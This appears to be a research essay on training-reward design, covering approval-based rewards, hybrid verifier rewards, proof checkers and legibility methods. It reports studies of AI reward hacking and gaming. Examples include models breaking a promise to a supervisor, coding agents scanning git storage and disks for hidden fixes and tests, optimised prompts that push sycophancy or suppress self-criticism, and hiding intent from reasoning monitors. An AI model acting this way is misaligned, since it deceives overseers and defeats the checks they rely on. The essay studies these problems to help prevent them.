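The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), reports another test, in which the model had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that it needed to finish its task. A version from late in training broke its promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task and the company's leaders wanted honesty, but only 9% of the time if it had learned the reverse. For a version from early in training, the figures were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78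 percentage points during training.

The trend was weaker on some of the coding tasks. Later versions might simply have absorbed the documents better, but Højmark and colleagues checked this and several other explanations and found none adequate. When they tested the method on models they had trained to please one party, it usually identified the right party, but it failed on three of four sets of tasks for the model trained to please users. The best support comes from a model that other researchers had trained to hack its rewards. Its average gap in favour of the grader was 86 points, compared with 33 for the same model without that training.

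These results come from ordinary large-scale RL, so they don't show whether MONA would have the same effect. But MONA still gives the agent an incentive to please the overseer. A stronger overseer is harder to please by deception, but it doesn't by itself teach the agent to care about anything other than pleasing it.

Reward-seeking could also hide the strategies that a better overseer is meant to credit. In the coding tests, models often dropped the style that users were said to want and adopted the one they believed the grader preferred. An agent that expected its overseer to favour the textbook method might likewise use it, even after finding a better one. If developers then replaced the overseer with one that could recognise the better method, the agent might still not propose that method until it learned that the new overseer had different preferences.

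## Adding credit for verified outcomes: code tests and machine-checked proofs

Even a strong overseer has to see some merit in a strategy before rewarding it. In some tasks, an automatic check called a verifier can assess the result instead. Examples are a test suite, which runs a program on chosen inputs, and a proof checker, which goes through a mathematical proof line by line. Like the rules of Go, a verifier gives an unfamiliar method the same credit as a familiar one, but it also gives that credit to any other work that passes, even if it is flawed. Developers can therefore combine approval with credit for a verified outcome in a hybrid reward, so that each makes up for some of the other's mistakes.

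### Three ways to combine approval with results

Let $A$ be the overseer's approval and $V$ the verified result, each on a scale from 0 to 1. $V$ could be the share of tests that a program passes or, if the check gives only a pass or a fail, the share of attempts that pass. The simplest hybrid is a weighted sum:

$$R = (1-w)A + wV$$

With $w = 0$ the agent earns approval alone, and with $w = 1$ it earns only what the verifier gives.

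With a gate, work earns its approval score, $A$, if the result passes and nothing if it fails. The average reward is therefore $A \times V$, where $V$ is the probability of passing.

M-step optimisation credits each action with the real rewards from the next $M$ steps and uses approval to cover everything after that. Farquhar and colleagues describe it as a way to move gradually from MONA to ordinary RL.

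Developers have to choose both how much a result counts, which the sum and the gate determine, and how far back credit for it goes, which $M$ determines. If they pass the verified result back to every step of an episode, as ordinary RL does, any weight above zero rewards the agent to some extent for setting up a multi-step hack. If they credit only the step that produced the result, the early steps of an unusual plan earn reward only from approval.

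### Choosing the weight

Suppose an agent could approach a programming task in three ways. The conventional approach looks good to the overseer but passes only 60% of the tests, so $A = 0.7$ and $V = 0.6$. A novel approach passes every test, but the overseer can't see why it should work, so $A = 0.3$ and $V = 1$. An exploit recognises the test inputs and returns the expected outputs without solving the problem. It also passes every test, and it looks ordinary enough to get $A = 0.4$. (All these numbers are invented.) The weighted sum gives them

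$$R_{\text{conventional}} = 0.7 - 0.1w \qquad R_{\text{novel}} = 0.3 + 0.7w \qquad R_{\text{exploit}} = 0.4 + 0.6w$$

As the weight $w$ on results rises, the exploit overtakes the conventional approach at $w = 0.3/0.7 \approx 0.43$, while the novel approach does so only at $w = 0.5$. Between those weights, training favours the exploit over honest conventional work and still discourages the novel approach. Above 0.5, the novel approach receives more reward than the conventional one, but the exploit receives the most until $w = 1$, where it ties with the novel approach.

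No choice of weight puts the novel approach first. It and the exploit both pass the verifier, so they get equal credit for that. The sum then ranks them by the overseer's approval, which is slightly higher for the exploit.

A better verifier would help. If the exploit passes with probability $q$, its average reward is $0.4(1-w) + wq$. At $w = 0.6$ this is $0.16 + 0.6q$, compared with 0.64 for the conventional approach and 0.72 for the novel one. The exploit therefore stays below the conventional approach only when $q < 0.8$. For other weights, the condition is

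$$q < 0.3 + \frac{0.3}{w}$$

so the limit is 0.9 at $w = 0.5$ and 0.6 at $w = 1$. The more the reward depends on results, the more often the verifier has to catch the exploit.

A better overseer would help too, but at $w = 0.6$ approval has little influence. If the exploit always passed, the overseer would have to lower its approval of the exploit from 0.4 to below 0.1 for the conventional approach to score higher.

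| Approach | Approval alone | Weighted sum, $w = 0.6$ | Gate, $A \times V$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.42 |
| Novel | 0.30 | 0.72 | 0.30 |
| Exploit that always passes | 0.40 | 0.76 | 0.40 |
| Exploit that passes half the time | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.20 |
| Exploit that never passes | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.00 |

### What a gate does to unfamiliar work

The gate scores the novel approach lower than the conventional one, at 0.30 against 0.42, even though the novel approach always works. A gate stops an overseer from rewarding persuasive failures, but it can't raise the reward for a success the overseer dislikes, because passing the check never earns more than the overseer's approval.

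The agent also can't learn from a gated reward while every attempt fails, because all the rewards are zero. Under the weighted sum, the overseer can still give the more promising failures higher scores.

A milder gate rewards the passing result itself and adds approval as a bonus, for example $R = V(1 + kA)$. With $k = 1$, the conventional approach scores 1.02 and the novel one 1.30, and the novel approach scores higher as long as $k$ is below about 3.3. The exploit scores 1.40 if it always passes, so the verifier still has to reject it.

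*Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) surveys several hybrids like this for mathematics and programming. Most combine a verified answer with a process reward, which scores the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning. A process reward resembles approval, although developers sometimes train the scoring model on outcomes. One method, Posterior-GRPO, adds the process reward to a program's score only if the program works. Another, PAPO, uses it only to compare the quality of reasoning among correct answers. In the PAPO experiments, a model trained on process rewards alone hacked them, and its training collapsed.

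Some ways of combining process scores with outcome checks would probably discourage unfamiliar methods. When PROF selects attempts to train on, it keeps correct ones with high process scores and wrong ones with low process scores. This removes lucky guesses with bad reasoning. But a correct solution that uses a method the scoring model doesn't recognise would get a similarly low score, so PROF would discard it too.

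PURE, another method in the survey, has a similar drawback. It scores a solution mainly by its worst step, to stop models from padding their solutions with correct but pointless steps. Suppose three steps score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9. Adding five trivial steps worth 0.95 each would raise their sum from 2.6 to 7.35, but PURE gives both versions 0.8, so padding gains nothing. PURE also mixes in a small number of verified rewards. However, if one step of a valid solution is unfamiliar and scores only 0.3, the whole solution gets a process reward of 0.3. Both drawbacks are inferred from how the methods calculate their rewards, not from experiments on novelty.

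EVOL-RL, unusually, rewards novelty directly. The model answers each question many times, and the most common answer counts as correct. The reward then includes a bonus for responses that differ in meaning from the others. Liu and colleagues report that this kept the model's solutions diverse and made it more accurate than a similar method without the bonus did, both on single attempts and when only one of several attempts had to be correct. The bonus can reward an unusual route to the most common answer, but a majority vote is a weak verifier because it counts a correct answer as wrong when most responses disagree with it.

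### Counting real rewards for a few steps

If we count the current step as the first, M-step optimisation chooses actions to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j=i}^{i+M-1}\gamma^{\,j-i}\, r^I(s_j,a_j) \;+\; r^A(s_{i+M-1},a_{i+M-1})\right]$$

The sum contains the real rewards for $M$ steps, and the last term is the overseer's approval of the final step in that window. With $M = 1$ this is MONA, and when $M$ covers the whole episode it is in effect ordinary RL. (The formula that Farquhar and colleagues print starts and stops counting slightly differently, but in their experiments $M = 1$ means MONA.)

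Lowering the discount $\gamma$ would also make an agent more short-sighted, but the weight given to rewards would shrink gradually with distance. With $\gamma = 0.5$, a reward three steps away counts for an eighth of its value, so a large enough reward could still outweigh everything nearer. M-step optimisation can count nearby rewards in full and give no direct credit for anything outside the M-step window.

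The overseer valued the earlier action at 3 because it didn't foresee the follow-up move worth 10, so an agent trained with MONA wouldn't take that action. With a window of two steps ($M = 2$), the first action also gets credit for the second move, which the overseer approves at 10 once the agent has made it. The agent can then learn the combination without anyone predicting it.

But the test-writing experiment also had two steps, so $M = 2$ is ordinary RL there. A window long enough to credit the good combination also credits writing trivial tests and then a poor program that passes them.

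Farquhar and colleagues varied the window $M$ from 1 to 50, the length of a full game, in Camera Dropbox, the grid game in which an agent can block a camera to score with two boxes. With exact approval, the agent behaved as intended at $M = 1$, but agents with longer windows, which included the point for the second box, learned to block the camera.

When the approval was noisy, an agent with a short window often failed to solve the task. With a longer window it behaved as intended, and with an even longer one it hacked. Noisier approval needed longer windows, probably because random errors can make a useless position look attractive until real rewards correct the mistake. Even with a lot of noise, some window lengths gave good performance without hacking.

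How long the window can be before hacking appears depends on the hack. In another version of the game, Farquhar and colleagues used four semi-transparent boxes and varied whether the agent needed one, two or three to block the camera. The more boxes it needed, the longer the window could be. Enlarging the grid made both the hack and the intended behaviour take longer, but the overall pattern stayed the same.

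Developers could therefore credit a discovery that pays off within five steps if every hack takes at least ten, but if a hack takes three, any window long enough for the discovery would also allow the hack. In a real task they wouldn't know how long the shortest hack is, and Farquhar and colleagues recommend a conservative estimate. The experiment measured whether agents completed the task or hacked it, not whether their strategies were new, so it doesn't show how long a window a typical discovery would need.

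A longer window usually makes an agent both more capable and more likely to hack, but Farquhar and colleagues construct a three-step exception. An agent that optimizes over one step ($M = 1$) earns 91, while one that optimizes over two ($M = 2$) earns −91. Rewards of 1, −10 and 100 on one path and −1, 10 and −100 on the other would produce this. The one-step agent compares only the first rewards, 1 and −1, and happens to choose the good path. The two-step agent compares the sums of the first two rewards, −9 and 9, and chooses the bad one.

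The cutoff is also only a partial barrier. With $M = 2$, the reward at step three affects what the agent learns to do at step two, which affects the credit for step one. Farquhar and colleagues call this indirect effect hard to predict but expect it to be less harmful than optimising directly for the later reward. An agent could also carry out a hack longer than its window if the preparation happened to be rewarded early, but they consider this much less dangerous than training that searches for such hacks.

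### Test suites and agents that look for the answer

Developers of coding agents rely mostly on verified results, which puts them close to $w = 1$. They typically take a public software project as it was just before someone fixed a bug, give the agent a description of the bug, and run hidden tests on the agent's solution. The agent can earn credit for a fix that no programmer would have written. But if the developers forget to remove later versions of the project, the agent can find the original fix and copy it. Better tests wouldn't catch this, because the copied fix is correct.

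Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, examined whether coding models look for the answer even when it isn't there. Nine models tried each of 20 difficult tasks from Linux, the video software FFmpeg and the compiler project LLVM three times. Gui blocked network access, removed all later versions from each project's history and let the models read files but not change them.

Nearly every model still searched for the answer. In the mildest attempts, models looked for later versions of the project online or on other branches of its history. In more serious ones, they searched the raw storage of git, the program that records a project's versions, for deleted copies. In the most serious, they scanned the whole disk for another copy of the source code or the hidden tests. The exception was Claude Opus 4.8, which only looked up installed packages in a task about repairing a build system. Gui considers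 this ordinary engineering.

One DeepSeek model, working on a timing bug in Linux, reasoned that it was in a benchmark and that the fix might still be in the repository. It searched the history, the network and the disk before making its own plan. A GLM model working on an FFmpeg bug recalled that a fix existed and tried to download it. When the download failed, it worked out a fix from the code.

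The models searched most on hard tasks. None searched when asked to correct an email address in a copyright notice or add a missing file type, but seven of the eight models other than Claude searched on a harder task about debugging information in LLVM. Lyu and colleagues saw the same pattern with a judge model.

Gui counted attempts rather than successes, and some of the commands may have had a legitimate purpose. A programmer might list a folder of system libraries for reasons other than finding the answer. Gui believes that the models learned this shortcut during training in environments that leaked answers. This is plausible, but the study didn't train any models to test it. The study also left out OpenAI's GPT models.

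In terms of the earlier example, Gui's precautions reduced $q$ for this exploit to about zero, whereas it would be close to 1 in a leaky environment. Gui cites a report from Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, which found that one leading model had retrieved the known fix instead of deriving it in most of its successful solutions. Blocking access to the project's history and the web lowered that model's score substantially. Training on such results would reward copying what people had already done at least as much as finding a new method.

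Approval could help here because the searches are easy to see in the log. Copying a fix also takes at least two steps, finding it and then using it. If developers credited the test result only to the step that submits the code, and rewarded the search by approval alone, the agent would have no reason to search unless the overseer approved of the search. A probing judge that inspected only the finished code would miss the problem, because the code need not show where it came from.

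Learned hacks may also affect behaviour outside the tests. *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., 2025), which Gui cites, connected them to wider misalignment. The comparison of weights above leaves out this harm because it counts an exploit only as one undeserved reward. If rewarding a hack also makes a model less trustworthy in other tasks, developers should require a lower $q$ before giving results much weight.

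### Subtracting penalties for known hacks

Another hybrid starts with the verified result and subtracts a penalty for each hack developers already know. Bin Tarek and Beheshti (2025), in *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards*, tried this with multiple-choice medical questions. They told a model to write its reasoning in one marked section and its answer in another. Earlier work had found that models trained only on correct answers sometimes skipped the reasoning or put it in the wrong place.

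Their reward was

$$R = 1.0\,R_{\text{binary}} - 0.5\,P_{\text{answer}} - 0.3\,P_{\text{structural}}$$

The first term is 1 for a correct answer in the proper format, 0 for a wrong answer in the proper format, and −1 for a wrong answer in a format that resembles one of the hacks. $P_{\text{answer}}$ is based on the similarity between the reasoning section and stock phrases such as "the correct answer is". If the similarity exceeds a threshold, the penalty equals the similarity. $P_{\text{structural}}$ is a fixed penalty for writing too many words before the reasoning section.

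For example, a response that only announces its answer and has a similarity of 0.8 to one of the phrases would lose 0.4. A correct answer earns 1 with proper reasoning and 0.6 without, while a wrong answer earns 0 with proper reasoning and −1.4 without. Skipping the reasoning therefore lowers the model's reward whether or not its answer is right.

Bin Tarek and Beheshti trained two small models on 1,000 questions and tested them on 200 similar questions and 200 from a different collection. They compared each model with a version of it trained without the penalties.

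| Model and questions | Hacking rate without penalties | Hacking rate with penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, similar questions | 23% | 5% |
| Qwen, different collection | 45% | 20% |
| Llama, similar questions | 11% | 6% |
| Llama, different collection | 32% | 36% |

The penalties worked on questions like those in training, but on the other collection Llama hacked slightly more and its accuracy fell from 20% to 15%. Bin Tarek and Beheshti suggest that the questions in that collection covered a wider range of knowledge. With models this small and so few questions, some of the differences may be due to chance.

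The hacking rate was also measured with the same phrase comparison and word count as the penalties, so a model that learned to announce its answer in words unlike the stock phrases would have appeared to stop hacking. Fifteen people who compared responses preferred the trained Llama model's to the original model's, but they saw none from a model trained without penalties, so their preference doesn't isolate the effect of the penalties.

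A narrow penalty has an advantage over low approval because it leaves most unfamiliar strategies alone. But it works only if developers know the hacks in advance, and a rule about format can still penalize honest work. For example, a response that states its conclusion first and then justifies it well might resemble the stock phrases closely enough to lose reward.

### Proofs that no one would have approved

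A proof checker is much harder to fool than a test suite. A test suite runs a program on a limited number of inputs, so the program can pass every test and still fail on other inputs. Lean, a programming language for writing mathematics, has a checker that accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier steps, definitions and stated assumptions.

In October 2026, OpenAI released hundreds of mathematical results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, even finding an approximate answer is extremely hard. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) quotes the first impressions of Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards a proof for years. She found the paper almost unreadable without AI help and called its central construction "some alien craziness". The proof came with a Lean certificate. This proof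 is the clearest real counterpart to the novel approach in the example, with a low $A$ from an expert reader and $V = 1$ from the checker.

The following month, Anthropic's and OpenAI's models each proved that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem. The result concerns two formulas that look nearly the same. For a two-by-two table of numbers with $a$ and $b$ in the top row and $c$ and $d$ in the bottom row, they are

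$$\text{determinant} = ad - bc \qquad\qquad \text{permanent} = ad + bc$$

For larger tables, both formulas add up products that take one number from each row and column, but only the determinant puts a minus sign on some of them. Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that the minus signs make a shortcut possible. With it, the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute the determinant grows only as a fixed power of the table's size $n$. The new theorem rules out any such shortcut for the permanent.

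Anthropic's proof shows that the permanent needs at least $2^{c(\log n)^{4/3}}$ operations for some constant $c > 0$ once $n$ is large enough. With logarithms to base 2, this is the same as

$$n^{\,c(\log n)^{1/3}}$$

The exponent keeps growing with $n$, so the number of operations eventually exceeds $n^2$, $n^{10}$ and every other fixed power. Aaronson (2026) notes in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* that OpenAI's proof gives a slightly weaker bound, with 5/4 in place of 4/3.

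Both proofs that VP≠VNP come with Lean versions. 张 (2026), in *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明*, reports that they share some ideas but differ at key steps, and quotes the Cambridge researcher Tom Gur as saying that the advance went far beyond the techniques mathematicians had. An overseer who knew only those techniques would have had little basis for approving the early steps of either proof. With a machine checker, both proofs can earn credit without anyone having to judge which approach is promising.

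When a verifier is this reliable, approval adds little to the final judgement. With $w = 1$ and $q = 0$, the three approaches in the example earn 0.6, 1 and 0, which ranks them correctly. Approval may still be useful during training, since a checker gives no reward until the agent completes a proof. An overseer could encourage promising partial work, but this might steer the agent back towards familiar methods.

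### Checking that the statement says what people meant

A checker confirms that a proof establishes the statement written in Lean, but not that this statement is the one mathematicians had in mind. 新智元's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026), a Chinese news article, makes this point about Anthropic's proof of VP ≠ VNP. Lean checked every step of the 73,000-line proof, but people have to check that the definitions and conditions match the ones in the paper.

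Small differences in a Lean definition can change what a theorem means. The computations in this theorem may reuse an intermediate result any number of times. If the Lean definition accidentally forbade reuse, the theorem would cover only a more restricted kind of computation. The permanent might be hard for that kind and easy in general, so the theorem would be weaker. Lean would still accept the proof, and the final line could look the same.

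Assumptions need the same attention. Mintpath's Lean package *p-neq-np-lean* is presented as a machine-verified proof that P ≠ NP, a problem that remains open. According to its description, the proof has no gaps but adds two axioms, which are statements that Lean accepts without proof. These are supposed to be classical results proved elsewhere. Lean's acceptance shows only that the conclusion follows from the axioms as written, so a reader would have to check that each axiom matches a published theorem and that the final statement means P ≠ NP.

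This is still far less work than checking a whole proof. noze's company blog post *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* calculates that, for an earlier set of ten results from OpenAI, a reader would need to compare twelve formal statements with their intended meanings instead of reading 249 pages. The saving can be much greater. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that the Lean proof of the Generalised Riemann Hypothesis by Anthropic's models has 17.4 million lines. A person could never read all of it but could read the statement and the definitions it relies on.

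Lean's website hosts a leaderboard for AI systems. People can submit new problems, which go through careful review before joining the benchmark, and the software verifies solutions automatically. An agent that solves these problems has no influence over what it has to prove.

If an agent wrote both the formal statement and the proof, it could repeat the test-writing hack by choosing a statement that sounded right but was easy to prove. Ordinary RL would then reward the misleading statement when the checker accepted the proof. Developers could prevent this by choosing the statement beforehand, or by rewarding the statement only for the overseer's approval and applying the checker's reward only to the proof. The overseer would then have to understand the statement, but the agent could use any valid proof, however strange.

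## Keeping a learned strategy readable

A proof checker gives full credit to an argument that even an expert finds almost unreadable. Rewarding only results lets an agent succeed with strategies nobody understands, but it gives the agent no reason to make itself understood. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model from OpenAI's GPT-4 family on grade-school mathematics with a reward that depended only on the final answer. The model became more accurate, but its solutions grew longer, worked through each problem in several ways, and eventually became largely unintelligible.

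Hired checkers had 45 seconds to decide whether each solution was correct. They judged solutions from before the training reliably, but were slower and less accurate with later ones. The study measured correctness and ease of checking, not novelty. The problems were easy and had fairly standard solutions, so the model's writing probably became less clear because nothing in the reward kept it clear, rather than because the model had discovered better mathematics.

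### Results, reasons and causes

An overseer who asks for a readable strategy could mean any of these:

- **A readable result** is one that the overseer can check, however the agent reached it.
- **A readable reason** is an account the overseer can follow of why the action should work.
- **A faithful reason** is one that really produced the action.

An agent's output can be correct, readable or faithful without being all three. A proof can pass Lean's checks even if its readers can't see why it works. The loan summaries gave readable financial reasons, but the applicant's nationality determined their tone. An agent might admit that it chose an answer because a grading script would give it a higher score. That explanation would be readable and faithful even if the answer was wrong.

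Legibility, as Kirchner and colleagues use the term, describes the result, since a person can tell whether a solution is correct without knowing how the model found it. An overseer who has to approve an unfamiliar action in advance needs a reason they can understand, and if they also want to predict what the agent will do next time, the stated reason has to be the one that actually led to the action.

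### Storing what a model learns as text

RL normally stores what a model learns in its weights, which are billions of numbers that nobody can read. In *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, Biddulph and Carroll (2026) kept the weights fixed and improved only the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each task. In a post about the work, *Prompt optimization makes misalignment legible*, they call such methods "legible learning" because the updates are readable text.

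They used an existing method called GEPA. The argument for it in *GEPA* (2025) is that a model's attempt at a task consists almost entirely of text, and another model can learn more by reading that text than standard RL learns from a reward. One model, the executor, does the tasks, while a stronger one, the optimiser, rewrites the prompt:

1. The executor attempts ten training tasks using a prompt from the current pool.
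2. The optimiser reads the prompt, the attempts and their rewards, then writes a new prompt.
3. The executor repeats the ten tasks with the new prompt. If the average reward rises, the new prompt joins the pool and the executor tries it on 50 validation tasks.
4. The method picks the next prompt to improve from those with the best score on at least one validation task, favouring prompts that lead on many.

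The search ends after about 1,000 scored attempts and returns the prompt with the highest average. The fourth step lets a prompt that does unusually well on a few tasks survive with a mediocre average, which may give an odd strategy time to develop. A strategy can earn credit without an overseer's approval, but the optimiser must be able to put it into words.

### Three tasks with a built-in hack

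Biddulph and Carroll tested whether the prompts would reveal reward hacking. The executor was Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mid-sized open model, and the optimiser was GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro or Claude Opus 4.5. Each task had a flaw in its reward:

- In a multiple-choice exam, half the questions carried a hint pointing to a wrong answer, such as a black square beside it or a fake grading function. On those questions, only the hinted answer earned reward.
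- In a sycophancy task, users asked about delusional ideas, for example that streetlights were watching them. Notes on past conversations showed whether a user trusted AI blindly. The reward favoured agreeing with trusting users and giving sceptical users a sensible answer.
- In a word puzzle, the model linked two words through common phrases and then had to list possible faults in its own answer. The grader read this list, so honest criticism could lower the score.

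The researchers chose these hacks because a model can carry out any of them without reasoning about it first, so a monitor that reads the model's reasoning may find no trace of the hack.

The researchers measured four things. The proxy reward is the flawed score that training maximises, and the true reward is the score the researchers wanted. The hacking rate is how often the model hacks when it has the chance. Monitor recall is the share of hacked responses for which a monitor model finds the hack stated in the text. The monitor read the system prompt for models improved with GEPA and the written reasoning for models trained with RL.

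These are the results for the prompts with the highest proxy reward:

| Task | Proxy reward | True reward | Hacking rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam with hints (best prompt for each of six kinds of hint) | 0.86–0.90 | 0.38–0.40 | 94–100% |
| Sycophancy | 0.83 | 0.46 | 92% |
| Word puzzle | 0.63 | 0.24 | 92% |

A model that always follows the hints gets half the exam wrong, so its true reward can't exceed 0.5. The prompts hacked the reward as effectively as one would expect from an ordinary outcome reward, but the hacks were written plainly in their text. One exam prompt contained a rule to pick any option marked with a black square, whatever the question. The sycophancy prompt sorted users into believers and sceptics, and recommended citing quantum physics to the believers. The word-puzzle prompt included the instruction "Never say 'Invalid' or express doubt about your own answer."

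### How prompts compare with RL reasoning

Biddulph and Carroll also trained the executor with RL on the same flawed rewards. Monitor recall differed most in the word puzzle. Among models that hacked often, it was 0.93 for the prompts and 0.01 for the RL models' reasoning, so a monitor reading only that reasoning would have missed nearly every hack.

Part of that gap comes from the instructions. In most of the GEPA runs, including all those in the table, the optimiser was told to look for reward hacks. Without that request, only one of nine word-puzzle runs produced frequent hacking, and recall for its prompts was 0.32. The sycophancy task also had only one such run. Biddulph and Carroll suspect that the optimisers' safety training made them less likely to suggest hacks. An innocent-looking prompt is therefore weak evidence that a reward has no flaw, since the optimiser may not have looked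 for one.

Recall also depends on the monitor. For the RL models that hacked most in the sycophancy task, it was 0.45 with GPT-5 as the monitor, but the researchers estimate that it would be about 0.75 with Claude Opus 5. The two monitors disagreed on 18% of a sample of RL reasoning and 4.2% of a sample of prompts. A prompt usually contains the hack as a plain instruction, while reasoning is often ambiguous. In one case, the model noted which answer the user believed, tried to understand why it was right, and then gave that answer without stating that the user's belief had decided its choice.

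### Removing a hack from the text

Making a hack readable doesn't reduce the reward the agent earns from it, but it does let people find the hack and delete it. Biddulph and Carroll had a model remove the hacking instructions from each prompt and keep the rest, with no retraining. The edit to one sycophancy prompt took the compassionate, factual reply previously reserved for sceptics and applied it to everyone. In the word puzzle, editing reduced the average hacking rate from 47.0% to 24.7% and raised the true reward from 0.392 to 0.492.

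The editing model was given a definition of the specific hack to look for. When it had just a general definition of reward hacking, the word-puzzle hacking rate fell only to 43.4%. The model left in instructions such as "Do NOT include critique" because it had no information that users had asked for a critique. In the other two tasks, the general definition worked about as well as the specific one.

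An editor who knows about one hack can still leave another in place. One edited word-puzzle prompt still contained advice that ordinary pairs such as "The car" would score well, although the task required set phrases whose meaning goes beyond the individual words. The researchers had defined the hack as a lack of self-criticism, so their definition didn't cover this loophole. An overseer reading an unfamiliar strategy would have the same difficulty telling whether a clearly written instruction is clever or exploits the grader.

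Text at least makes it easier to find out what each instruction does. An overseer can delete a line, run the model again and see whether its behaviour changes. This tests whether the stated reason is faithful. Biddulph and Carroll used a similar procedure to shorten their prompts. In every task, they could cut prompts to less than half their length while keeping at least 95% of the reward, and the shorter prompts stated the hack as reliably as the originals.

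### What a prompt can leave out

Some prompts led the executor to hack without describing the hack. One recommended jargon such as "Quantum" and "RFID", which led the executor to support delusions with pseudoscience. Another described the executor as a logic engine that interacts with a grading script, and the executor then copied the script's answer more often. These cases were rare, and many were left over after editing. Biddulph and Carroll think a careful reader would notice that such lines look odd.

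A hack also need not appear in the prompt if the executor already commits it without encouragement. In an early version of the word puzzle, the executor rarely criticised itself whatever its prompt contained, so adding an instruction against self-criticism did not help the search.

A prompt can also describe a hack that the executor doesn't carry out. One kind of exam hint was the model's own previous answer, which the user's message asked it not to anchor on. The executor often followed the user's request over the system prompt. Deleting that request raised the average reward for one prompt from 0.69 to 0.87.

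Some strategies may also not fit in a prompt. In two of the three tasks, no prompt fully matched the reward that RL reached, although RL needed roughly 20 to 160 times as many attempts. Giving the optimiser an RL-trained model's responses narrowed the gap in the word puzzle, raising the reward by 0.177. Developers could use this method to translate what an RL model has learned into text, but the text might describe a different strategy that earns a similar reward.

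The experiments measured hacking and reward, not novelty, but they suggest that this method could keep a discovery readable when a capable model can notice it and write it down as advice. What AlphaGo learned about which positions win is spread across a network trained on an enormous number of games, and would probably not fit into a page of instructions.

### Training solutions that a weaker model can check

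Two years earlier, Kirchner and colleagues had instead changed the reward to keep the model's solutions checkable. In a prover–verifier game, a strong model called the prover writes solutions, and a weaker one called the verifier estimates whether they are correct. The prover must convince the verifier with correct solutions in its helpful role and with wrong ones in its sneaky role.

Each round begins by training a fresh verifier on correct and incorrect solutions, including those from earlier rounds. The prover then trains against that verifier. Let $V'$ be how far a solution's verifier score lies above the average for other attempts at the same problem. The reward is

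$$R = \begin{cases} V' & \text{if } V' > 0 \text{ and the solution suits the role} \\ -V' & \text{if } V' > 0 \text{ and it does not} \\ -1 & \text{if } V' \le 0 \end{cases}$$

The helpful prover is meant to give correct solutions and the sneaky prover wrong ones. The next verifier learns from the sneaky solutions to catch mistakes that earlier verifiers missed, so the helpful prover can't rely on those mistakes for long.

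The results carried over to people. Over successive rounds, the hired checkers became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions. By the end, its solutions were as easy to check as those from before training, and more of them were correct. The sneaky prover's mistakes became harder for people to spot, though Kirchner and colleagues warn that this finding came from a pilot study with design flaws.

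The method worked when the verifier had been trained with about a thousandth of the computing power used for the prover. Training became unstable when that share was a ten-thousandth, and solutions were accurate but hard to read when the verifier was as large as the prover. The method also needs problems with known answers, which rules out many of the tasks where an overseer most needs help.

This reward could penalise correct solutions that use unfamiliar methods. Suppose a helpful prover writes three solutions to a problem. The verifier scores a correct textbook solution 2 above average, a plausible wrong one 1 above, and a correct one that uses a method unfamiliar to the verifier 3 below. Their rewards are 2, −1 and −1, so training discourages the unfamiliar solution as much as the wrong one. Kirchner and colleagues also tried giving the helpful prover a higher reward for any correct solution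 than for any wrong one, but the verifiers did not become steadily harder to fool.

### Separating the solver from the writer

Training models to write checkable solutions made them less accurate than training them only to be correct, a loss researchers call the legibility tax. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put Kirchner and colleagues' results at about 60% accuracy with the game and 80% when training rewarded only correctness. Kirchner and colleagues suspected the tax was higher than necessary because the model had to work out the problem and present its solution in the same text. They suggested letting one model solve the problem and training another to write up the answer.

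Kim and Lee did this with small open models. They trained a solver purely for correctness and then froze it. A second model, the translator, learned to rewrite the solver's work so that a verifier could check it, while keeping the same final answer. When the solver was wrong, the translator lost reward for making the answer more convincing than average.

The solver got 57.0% of test problems right, and the translated solutions got 56.9%. A model trained in the ordinary game got only 22.3%. That comparison may exaggerate the benefit, since Kim and Lee acknowledge that the ordinary prover had no room to reason before writing its proof. Kim and Lee saw the translations become shorter and more structured, but didn't test them on people.

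The solver is free to use any method that works, however unfamiliar, because nobody has to follow its own reasoning. But Kim and Lee call a translation faithful if it has the same final answer, as 99.8% did, even if it doesn't describe how the solver got there. The translator could therefore replace a strange new method with a textbook argument. This may be good enough for a mathematics problem, since the argument can be checked on its own. But an overseer deciding whether an agent should repeat its strategy on a real computer would need to know what the agent did.

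### When explanations earn reward

An agent could instead explain each action before the overseer evaluates it. MONA allows this, since the overseer's approval still doesn't depend on real outcomes. An explanation could help an unfamiliar action earn approval, but Farquhar and colleagues warn that it can also make single-step hacking more likely, because the agent gains from being persuasive.

Byrnes expects the explanations to become dishonest gradually. At first the agent would explain clearly why it was proposing a step. Its explanations would then grow more elaborate and become subtly manipulative, then outright false where auditors couldn't check the facts. He considers this much less dangerous than an agent manipulating people into helping it escape. But it would be a serious problem for an overseer trying to credit discoveries, because the explanations would be least reliable for the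 strategies the overseer knew least about.

Byrnes's argument is a prediction, but an experiment by Kirchner and colleagues shows that training a model to persuade can make it inaccurate. They rewarded a prover only for convincing the verifier, not for being correct, and in the early rounds its accuracy on training problems fell below 20%. Retraining the verifier on the results generally delayed this collapse, and eventually some verifiers prevented it for a whole round. In another pilot study, which had design flaws, people did not get significantly better at judging the solutions.

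If developers penalise suspicious steps in a model's visible reasoning to keep its explanations honest, the model can learn to hide its intent. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) address this risk in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, and it is one of Kirchner and colleagues' reasons for suggesting a separate translator. Farquhar and colleagues compare training against a weak monitor to breeding bacteria that resist antibiotics.

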